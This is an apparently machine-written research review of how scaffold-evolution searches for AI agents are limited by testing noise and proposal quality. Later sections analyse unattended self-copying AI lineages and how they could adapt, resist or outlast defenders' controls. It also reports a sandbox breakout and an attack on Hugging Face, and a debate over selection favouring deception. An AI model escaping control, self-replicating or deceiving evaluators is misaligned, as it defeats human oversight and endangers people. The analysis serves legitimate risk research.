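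Gideoni and colleagues ran ShinkaEvolve and two simpler methods on nine problems that Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve had worked on, spending $20 on model calls per method for each problem. The first simpler method was random sampling, as in their scaffold experiment. The second, sequential sampling, generates 20 programs at a time and shows the model three working programs from the previous batch, chosen at random rather than by score. The table gives four of the results. AlphaEvolve's budget is unknown but was probably much larger.

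| Problem | AlphaEvolve | ShinkaEvolve | Random sampling | Sequential sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circle packing (higher is better) | 2.63586 | 2.63598 | 2.632 | 2.63590 |
| 11 points in a triangle (higher is better) | 0.0365 | 0.0356 | 0.0334 | 0.0365 |
| Spheres touching a central sphere in 11 dimensions (higher is better) | 593 | 402 | 438 | 438 |
| Uncertainty inequality (lower is better) | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 |

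Sequential sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on six of the nine problems, and random sampling did so on four. ShinkaEvolve ran only once per problem, so these counts don't establish which method is best. They do suggest that choosing parents by score added little, even though every score was exact.

Rewriting the problem improved the result more than the choice of search method did. The uncertainty inequality concerns a function and its Fourier transform, and all the methods lowered the earlier bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521 by adjusting three coefficients. Gideoni and colleagues then rewrote the problem to allow more coefficients and avoid some rounding errors. With the same $20 budget, ShinkaEvolve and both simple methods reached 0.3482, an improvement roughly 20 times as large as the one from searching the original version.

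In the sphere problem, mathematicians knew an arrangement of 592 spheres before AlphaEvolve found one of 593. The models tended to build an arrangement from scratch instead of extending a known one, and they ended more than 150 spheres short, a gap that better tests would not have closed.

Prior knowledge can help one method but not another. ShinkaEvolve found its best-known bound in all three runs with its default prompt, which contains expert hints about circle packing, but in only one of three with a plain description of the problem. Both simple methods did worse with the same hints than without them.

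### Agents that finish more tasks without answering better

Scaffold searches also plateau, but noisy scores make the cause harder to identify. The search may have run out of good edits, or the improvements may have become too small to detect.

Tian and colleagues sorted the failed runs of their travel-planning agents by cause. In some, the agent repeated the same tool call or used up nearly all its steps. In others, it showed no sign of trouble but delivered a poor plan. For the smaller model, Qwen3.5-4B, 13 rounds of evolution cut loops and exhausted runs from 64% to 37%. Poor plans rose from 10% to 28%, because many agents that no longer got stuck delivered poor plans instead. On tasks that both the bare model and the evolved agent finished, the evolved agent scored only 0.01 to 0.02 higher.

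A similar pattern appears in hardware debugging. In *Automatic Harness Evolution for Hardware Design Verification*, Seyoum and Mittur (2026) evolved scaffolds for 12 tasks from NVIDIA in which an agent must find the function that caused a failure. The table compares agents before and after evolution. The web tasks come from WebArena-Lite, a benchmark that Tian and colleagues also used.

| Tasks and model | Runs that produced an answer | Quality of those answers |
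|---|---|---|
| Travel planning, Qwen3.5-4B | 59% to 88% | Average score 0.27 to 0.33 |
| Travel planning, Qwen3.5-9B | 97% to 99% | Average score 0.31 to 0.39 |
| Web navigation, Qwen3.5-9B | 49% to 77% | 47% to 44% correct |
| Hardware debugging, Kimi K3 | 57% to 100% | 50% to 35% correct |

The second row shows that scaffold edits can also improve the answers. In the other rows, the edits mainly helped agents finish. In hardware debugging, 26 more attempts out of 60 reached an answer, but only four more were correct, a gain that could be due to chance.

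Most of the second row's improvement came in the first of five rounds, which raised the agent's score from 0.305 to 0.377, and the final score was 0.390. The last four edits each scored between 0.018 and 0.033 below the current agent. Each gap is within the noise, but the average difference is about two standard errors below zero, so more runs would probably have confirmed that these edits were bad. Drift between nights could also explain some of the gap.

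Tian and colleagues attribute the plateau to the information the proposer received. Its summary of each round began with statistics about the scaffold's own checks and never listed the requirements that the poor plans had broken. This explanation is plausible but unproven, since a first attempt to list those requirements, with Gemma 4 12B, brought no clear gain. The executor can also limit progress. Three small models whose initial plans scored only 0.13 to 0.17 showed no measurable gain after five rounds each.

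Scores can also start rising again after a plateau, so someone who stops the search early might mistake the plateau for a ceiling. On WebArena-Lite, the score rose by 0.14 over 13 rounds, and 0.12 of that came from a single edit in round 10, which let the agent see the last two web pages instead of one.

Seyoum and Mittur planned a search of 300 generations with MiniMax M3 as the executor, but ended it after 72 because it had stopped improving. Each generation had ten branches, so the search tried up to 720 scaffolds, of which only four replaced the current one. The number of tasks solved rose from one to five out of 12. Each scaffold ran only once on each task, which gives a standard error of about 14 percentage points near 40% success. The results therefore can't show whether the search stalled because it lacked good variants or because the tests failed to identify them.

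Repeated runs showed that useful edits were hard to combine. Two evolved scaffolds for Kimi K3 had five attempts at each task. One solved 9 tasks at least once, the other solved 10, and together they solved 11. The later scaffold inherited the earlier one's rules but failed to solve a task that the earlier one could.

### Two ties with the stock scaffold

Nguyen, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Harness-Optimization Value Live?*, found that evolved prompts did no better than an empty one on ALFWorld, a benchmark of text-based household tasks such as finding and cleaning an object, and WebShop, a benchmark of online shopping tasks. They divided the prompt into four parts, for the agent's role, strategy, action format and self-control rules, and used GEPA to evolve them one at a time. Qwen2.5-7B wrote the edits and ran the tasks.

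In an ALFWorld experiment, GEPA accepted no edits, so the "evolved" prompt was identical to the stock prompt. The search had only 64 task runs, or 16 for each part of the prompt. Trying and accepting a single edit took about 16 runs: three with the old prompt, three with the new one and ten for validation. On 134 tasks, the evolved agent scored 65.7% and the stock agent 64.2%, but this difference was noise because both used the same prompt.

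The researchers then gave 32 runs to the self-control rules alone, and the agent scored 76.1%. The new rules told it not to repeat actions that had no effect, to open closed containers before taking things out, and to stop once it had finished. This 11.9-point gain remains statistically significant after correcting for testing four parts of the prompt. A repeat with 64 runs gained 8.2 points and a variation with a larger budget gained 5.2, but neither gain was significant, so the true gain may be smaller. The first tie therefore resulted mostly from spreading the test budget too thinly.

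The proposer's instructions may also have mattered. Evolving the whole prompt as one block used all 64 runs and produced no improvement. The successful search used half as many runs and limited the proposer to writing rules about self-control.

On WebShop, GEPA accepted no edits, even when all 64 runs went to the self-control rules. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that the shopping tasks lack recurring mistakes that a general rule could fix, but their evidence doesn't establish this. Each rejected edit used six runs, so the budget covered at most about ten proposals, all from a 7-billion-parameter model. Three evaluations of the same empty prompt scored 0.518, 0.535 and 0.545, so the test was also too noisy to reveal a small gain.

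### The quality of the edits

A proposer can fail by writing variants that don't run. When Gideoni and colleagues used ShinkaEvolve to design scaffolds for mathematics competition questions, about 60 of its 75 generations produced something they could test. In machine learning competitions, first drafts almost never ran without errors, so the researchers had the model debug each program before scoring it.

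*Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?* (2026) reports that when the Darwin Gödel Machine's agents edited themselves, 49% of attempts on SWE-bench and 75% on Polyglot produced a working agent. When the original agent did all the editing, the shares were 33% and 23%. On SWE-bench, the share rose from 43% in the first half of the self-editing run to 55% in the second, but fell from 42% to 23% when the original agent did all the editing.

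The working edits did not get better, though. Edits to stronger agents brought no larger gains than edits to weaker ones, and the average change in score fell by 2.1 points every ten generations. Self-editing seems to have helped by breaking fewer agents, not by producing better ideas. In the model at the start of this section, a 2.1-point fall would lower the limit from 5.1 points per generation to 3.0, even with perfect tests.

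The proposer can matter even more outside coding. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao et al., 2026) extended the Darwin Gödel Machine so that the part that proposes edits can also edit itself. The tasks included predicting whether a conference had accepted a paper and writing a reward function for training a simulated four-legged robot. The table gives median test scores from five searches of 100 iterations each.

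| System | Paper decisions | Robot rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 0.0 | 0.060 |
| Fixed proposer | 0.0 | 0.213 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine with instructions tailored by people | 0.590 | 0.348 |
| Proposer that can edit itself | 0.710 | 0.372 |

The starting agent scored zero on papers because its answers were in the wrong format. One task run is enough to show this, yet the median search with a fixed proposer still scored zero after 100 iterations. More test runs would have helped little. The scoring rules may make the failure look worse than it was, because an agent that did badly on a short test of either task was not fully tested on either.

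### What a proposer learns from task runs

A task run produces a log as well as a score, and the log can show why the agent failed. In *Meta-Harness*, a system for evolving scaffolds, the proposer can read the code, scores and full logs of earlier variants. According to *Elicitation or Expansion?* (2026), the system tests each new variant and keeps the results to guide later proposals.

*Meta-Harness* (2026) compares three versions of the proposer on a text classification task. With scores alone, the two reported accuracy figures were 34.6 and 41.3. With written summaries added to the scores, they were 34.9 and 38.7. With full logs, they were 50.0 and 56.7, both 15.4 points higher than with scores alone. The summaries may have left out details that the proposer needed.

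Comparing different agents may help too. In simulations, *Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026) found that evidence from such comparisons narrowed down the possible causes of a fault, which made an edit meant to fix it more likely to work.

Finding a fault usually takes far fewer runs than measuring the benefit of fixing it. Suppose a fault ruins 5% of an agent's runs. Ten runs have a 40% chance of including at least one example, and fifty have a 92% chance. One log of the fault can be enough to write an edit. If the edit removes the fault completely, the agent gains about 5 points. Assuming 20% disagreement, as before, reliably detecting that gain takes about 627 shared tasks, which means more than a thousand runs because both versions must attempt each task.

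Writing and testing are therefore not fully separate stages. The runs that test one variant also provide evidence for writing the next, so some of the resources counted as testing go to diagnosis. Cutting task runs could make later edits worse and selection less accurate. The effect should be small when the agent's weaknesses are visible in its code, as many were for ELITE, and larger when they appear only during long tasks.

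### How to find the limiting stage

You can find which stage limits a search by halving the time each one takes in turn and seeing which change raises the gain per hour more. The table shows the results for the earlier example, with eight variants, 28 runs each and one machine. The last row instead shows the effect of better edits, with their average harm halved from 2 points to 1.

| Change | Generation time | Expected gain per day |
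|---|---|---|
| None | 37.9 hours | 0.84 points |
| Writing takes half as long | 37.6 hours | 0.85 points |
| Each task run takes half as long | 19.2 hours | 1.66 points |
| Average harm falls by half | 37.9 hours | 1.48 points |

Testing limits the speed of this search, but better edits would help almost as much as faster tests, even though writing takes only about 1% of the time. A stage's share of the time therefore shows how much time a faster version would save, without accounting for the benefit of better output.

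Researchers can simulate faster testing by giving a search twice as many task runs, or faster writing by giving it twice as many edits, without counting the extra time. They would need several searches of each kind and a large held-out test, because a single search can do well by luck. Ren and colleagues' rerun of the Darwin Gödel Machine cost $45. If an ordinary search costs the same, and doubling the runs or edits at most doubles that, then three ordinary searches, three with extra runs and three with extra edits would cost up to $675, not including the final tests.

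Another check, which takes fewer resources, is to retest a sample of rejected variants. If many are clearly better than their parents, the search needs more accurate tests, and if almost none are, it needs better proposals. In the later generations of Hu and Tang's search, few variants seemed better than the current agent, and none by much, which suggests their proposer had become the main limit.

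Cheaper programs or faster checks don't always help. On the original uncertainty inequality, every method stopped at the same bound, so probably neither would have made a difference. In such cases, the next things to change are the proposer's model, the logs it can read and the parts of the agent or problem it can edit.

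## Lineages that run unattended, without a test suite

In the searches described so far, developers supplied the tasks, the answers and the computers. An agent lineage that copied itself from machine to machine without supervision would have none of these by default. It would need computing time for every copy, and no benchmark would show which variant was better. A variant's fitness would therefore be its growth rate, the rate at which it makes new copies minus the rate at which those copies stop running, instead of an expected score.

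The lineage could improve its scaffold in two ways. It could test variants deliberately, by running many copies of each and counting how many stop. Or it could keep copying, and the variants that last longer or copy faster would become more common. The second process already works in closed simulations. In Tierra, which the philosopher Maarten Boudry describes in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, small programs copy themselves and compete for memory and processor time. Parasites and arms races evolved there even though nobody scored the programs.

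### No documented case in the wild

As of the end of October 2026, no public report documents a lineage evolving its scaffold in the wild. The self-copying reported so far took place in experiments. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) consider the danger urgent, but they write in *Reply to Boudry* that this self-copying is "not yet a consequence of evolution".

Anthropic's study of self-copying models, published on 12 October, did not show that a small model can copy itself across consumer devices on its own, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers*. The outside experts interviewed for Engadget's *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?* (31 October) also expect self-replicating models in the future. One of them, Chris Canal of the evaluation company EquiStamp, would have started to worry about them in the summer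 of 2027.

A reader of Boudry's essays pointed to an incident in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke out of a sandbox and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. That was a serious loss of control, but an attack lasting a few days isn't evolution, which requires inherited differences that change how many copies survive over many generations.

### Counting losses or waiting for selection

An example with invented numbers shows how much the two ways of improving differ in speed. Suppose variant A loses copies at a steady rate of 10% a week and variant B at 8%. The lineage keeps 1,000 copies of each running by replacing every lost copy. With equal numbers of both, the total number of losses needed to tell two loss rates d_A and d_B apart is

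L = 4 × 7.84/(ln(d_A/d_B))².

The 7.84 reflects the same standard of proof as in the earlier formulas. Here L is about 630, and the two groups together lose 180 copies a week, so the test takes about 3.5 weeks.

Now suppose nobody counts anything, both variants copy at the same rate, and B starts as 1% of the population. The ratio of B to A grows by about 2% a week, the difference between the loss rates. Going from 1% to 50% means raising that ratio from 1/99 to 1, which takes

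t = ln(99)/0.02 = 230 weeks,

or more than four years. The table repeats both calculations for other loss rates.

| Weekly loss rates | Losses needed | Test with 1,000 copies of each | Passive selection, 1% to 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% and 5% | 65 | 0.4 weeks | 92 weeks |
| 10% and 8% | 630 | 3.5 weeks | 230 weeks |
| 10% and 9% | 2,825 | 15 weeks | 460 weeks |
| 10% and 9.5% | 11,919 | 61 weeks | 919 weeks |

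Halving the difference between variants roughly quadruples the length of the test but only doubles the time for passive selection. The test also takes longer when the population is smaller. With 100 copies of each variant it takes 35 weeks, and with 15 it takes about as long as passive selection. Deliberate testing is therefore much faster only for a lineage that is already large.

Passive selection also loses many good variants before they spread. Suppose both variants copy at 10% a week, so A's numbers hold steady while B's grow by 2%. If B begins as a single copy, the chance that its line survives is

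1 − 0.08/0.10 = 20%.

Four out of five improvements of this size would be lost by chance. Starting with ten copies of the variant cuts that risk to about 11%.

Passive selection has some advantages. It acts on every variant at once, and no copy has to keep records or replace the others when a test ends. It also acts on the full growth rate, which is the rate at which copies are made minus the rate at which they are lost. If B's weekly loss rate and copying rate were both 2 points lower, B would have no advantage, but a test that counted only losses would still favour it.

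### Why benchmark scores are a poor stand-in for survival

A lineage could shorten the wait by scoring variants on tasks with quick results, such as coding exercises with unit tests. It could also accept edits after reading the code, as ELITE does. Both methods would help if better coding meant longer survival, but a scaffold that solves more exercises might not last any longer than its parent.

Survival gives few results, and they arrive late. At these loss rates, a copy of A lasts 10 weeks on average and a copy of B 12.5 weeks, while a coding exercise gives a result in minutes. A single loss is also weak evidence about the variant, because the owner may have switched the machine off. Even ordinary benchmarks are noisier than many evolutionary methods assume. *DarwinX* (2026) points out that agent searches inherited their archives and cascades from systems that evolve programs, whose designers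 assumed that the same program always gets the same score.

Conditions can change before a test finishes. Suppose B's advantage depends on a condition that lasts ten weeks. In that time, passive selection would raise B's share from 1% to 1.2%. A test with 1,000 copies of each variant would finish 6.5 weeks before the advantage ended. A test with 100 copies of each would finish 25 weeks after it ended, and the lineage would switch to a variant that was no longer better.

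Testing on tasks also uses computing time that could have supported more copies. If a lineage spends a fifth of its computing time on tests and its copying rate falls in proportion, from 10% a week to 8%, the drop is as large as B's whole advantage over A. A short test can still be worthwhile, because copying slows only during the test and the advantage it finds may last. Constant testing is worthwhile only if it keeps finding improvements.

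### Darwinian, Lamarckian and agent-directed change

*Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) compares three ways a population can adapt after its environment changes. In Darwinian evolution, each line keeps its behaviour and only the number of individuals in each line changes. In Lamarckian evolution, individuals also learn and pass on what they have learned. In agent-directed evolution, individuals also write several variants of themselves and keep the best.

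In their model, every individual in a generation chooses between two actions. The first succeeds with probability p and the second with probability 1 − p, and individuals that choose the wrong one leave no descendants. If a share f of a line chooses the first action, the growth it loses compared with the best possible behaviour is

R = p ln(p/f) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − f)).

This loss, which Lo and Zhao call growth regret, is zero when f equals p, so a line does best by dividing its members between the two actions. If all of them chose the first action when p is 0.6, the line would have a 40% chance of dying out each generation. A self-copying lineage that moved every copy to the winner of its latest test would run a similar risk.

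Lo and Zhao then change p from 0.4 to 0.6, when only one individual in 10,000 has the right behaviour for the new value. Learning closes 10% of the remaining gap per generation, and each variant closes a random share of it, up to half. The middle column below gives their average number of generations to cut regret to 1% of its initial value. The last column converts these to time, assuming that evaluating one variant and completing one Darwinian generation each take as long as one round of learning.

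| Mechanism | Generations | Time, in rounds of learning |
|---|---|---|
| Darwinian | 145 | 145 |
| Lamarckian | 22 | 22 |
| Agent-directed, 1 variant | 6.2 | 12 |
| Agent-directed, 5 variants | 4.1 | 25 |
| Agent-directed, 10 variants | 3.9 | 43 |

More variants always speed up adaptation when time is counted in generations. But when the agent evaluates them one after another, ten variants take longer than learning alone. Even a single variant loses its advantage over learning if evaluating it takes more than about 2.5 rounds. Lo and Zhao also distinguish parallel from sequential testing, so their figure of 6.2 generations doesn't mean that an agent adapts 23 times as fast as natural selection in calendar time.

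The Darwinian figure is high mainly because the right behaviour starts out rare. Natural selection takes time proportional to ln(1/q)/Δ, where q is the initial share of the better type and Δ is its growth advantage per generation. With a share of 1% and an advantage of 0.02 a week, this gives 230 weeks, as in the earlier example.

Two of the model's assumptions favor agents. The first is that variants never make the agent worse, whereas many real edits break it. The second is that an outside evaluator identifies the best variant without error, but an unattended lineage has no such evaluator.

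Lo and Zhao also examine an evaluator with the wrong target. If it rewarded a behaviour of 0.55 when the best is 0.60, the agent would quickly remove about 94% of its original regret and then stop improving. Even if one individual in 10,000 already had the best behaviour, its descendants would need roughly 1,800 generations to take over, because their advantage would be so small. A target of 0.30 would more than double the original regret. A rough substitute for survival can therefore be very useful, but a bad one makes the lineage worse, and writing more variants speeds up the decline.

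Some evidence suggests that agents benefit from inherited experience. The Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa reports in *AI може да се научи да се разпространява без човешка намеса* that when Anthropic gave new copies of an agent the records of their predecessors, the copies' success rate on the tasks rose from 45% to between 61% and 84%. This is Lamarckian inheritance, and it requires no comparison of variants. But the researchers supplied the tasks, so the experiment doesn't show how much such records would help a lineage survive.

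Harris instead describes programs that design their successors along an endlessly branching tree. In this model, a lineage never returns to an earlier design, whereas DNA can mutate back to an earlier form. Harris measures a program's long-run success by its lineage exponent, the geometric mean across generations of its descendants' average fitness. A lineage that doubles in one generation and shrinks to 40% of that size in the next ends up at 80% of its original size, even though its average multiplier is 1.2. A lineage that grows by a steady 5% per generation does better. An edit that usually helps but occasionally destroys most of the copies can therefore be harmful overall.

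Harris assumes that people decide how much computing power each program gets. His equations could also describe an unattended lineage, with survival in place of human decisions, but only while each program's fitness stays fixed. The fitness of an unattended program would change with its surroundings.

### Is evolvable AI a Darwinian threat?

In 2023, the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks argued that natural selection favours AIs over humans. Boudry and Friederich replied in *The Selfish Machine?* that the outcome depends on who controls reproduction. They argued that developers keep the systems people find useful, much as farmers breed tame animals, and that this selection does not tend to produce selfish systems. But both philosophers accepted that AIs reproducing without supervision could be very dangerous.

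In *Evolvable AI: Threats of a new major transition in evolution*, published in PNAS in April 2026, Viktor Müller, Luc Steels and Eörs Szathmáry distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which people choose which systems reproduce, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which reproduction depends on which systems survive. They argue that some current methods, including the Darwin Gödel Machine, are moving towards the second kind. They also doubt that breeding keeps AI safe, because developers select AI for greater intelligence, which could weaken their control over it, whereas farmers select animals for traits like milk or fur. And once a model's weights are public, many people with different aims can copy and alter it.

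Boudry's response in PNAS, *Domesticated, not feral: Why evolvable AI is not yet a Darwinian threat*, condenses his earlier essay. In that essay, he rightly argues that the Darwin Gödel Machine is a case of breeding, because people chose the benchmarks that determine which of its agents reproduce. He adds that selection by many people with different aims is still breeding, as it is with dogs and crops.

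But that doesn't make breeding safe. In their reply, published in July, Müller and colleagues argue that developers can judge complex systems only by their behaviour, so tests may miss rare but catastrophic failures. Testing for rare failures does take many runs. At 95% confidence, ruling out a failure that happens once in 1,000 runs takes about 3,000 runs without a failure, and ruling out one that happens once in a million takes about 3 million. Deception is also a risk in Harris's model. If deceiving human evaluators adds to a program's fitness, selection favours both ability and deception, even though people allocate the computing power.

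In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry answers that today's models only appear to deceive, because their spread doesn't depend on whether they fool anyone. He thinks real drives for self-preservation would take millions of rounds of selection in the wild. 24 Chasa reports that a copy could take days. If each took three days, a million successive generations would take more than 8,000 years. But Boudry's estimate assumes blind selection, and an agent that rewrites itself with a purpose might need far fewer generations, though neither side has measured how many.

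They also disagree about what would happen if a lineage escaped. Müller and colleagues warn that any imperfect control will select for copies that resist it. Boudry accepts this but expects a long contest, like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, in which neither side wins permanently.

An incomplete control can still work if it removes each variant faster than that variant copies. Suppose all variants copy at 12% a week, and defenders raise the weekly loss rates to 30% for most copies and 20% for a resistant 1%. The resistant variant would reach half the population in 46 weeks instead of 230, but it would be shrinking by 8% a week, so 1,000 resistant copies would fall to about 25 in that time. Defenders could still fail if a new variant with a lower loss rate appeared before the last copies were gone.

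Both sides support banning the release of self-replicating agents, so the dispute is mainly about how close the danger is. In *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, Rana and Singh (2026) argue that regulators can't use the distinction between breeders and ecosystems until someone defines measurable limits. Copying rates, loss rates and the share of a variant's advantage that its descendants inherit would be obvious things to measure.

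### What follows for forecasts

The rate of editing is an upper bound on how often a lineage can adapt, because every change to its scaffold requires an edit, but it is a poor estimate of how often the lineage does adapt. At 15 minutes per edit, one agent could write about 35,000 edits a year. In the same year, a group of 2,000 copies, divided between two variants as in the example, could complete about 15 survival tests. Ten such groups could complete about 150, so a forecast needs the population size as well as the editing speed.

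Suppose the copies make 100 edits a week under passive selection, and 5% of those edits lower the loss rate from 10% to 8%. Typically, only one of the five helpful edits would survive early chance losses, and it would then take years to become common. Two good edits in different copies would also compete unless some copy combined them.

The bound limits the number of improvements but not their size. ELITE made most of its progress in its first accepted update, so a lineage whose scaffold has obvious faults might also improve almost as fast as it can edit until those faults are gone.

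Faster editing can also make a lineage shrink. Suppose its copies make new copies at a rate of 12% a week and disappear at 10%, and half of all edited copies don't work. If the lineage edits more than a third of its new copies without checking them, working copies will disappear faster than new ones replace them. A quick check that each copy runs would remove this limit on editing, but it wouldn't show which working copies will last longest.
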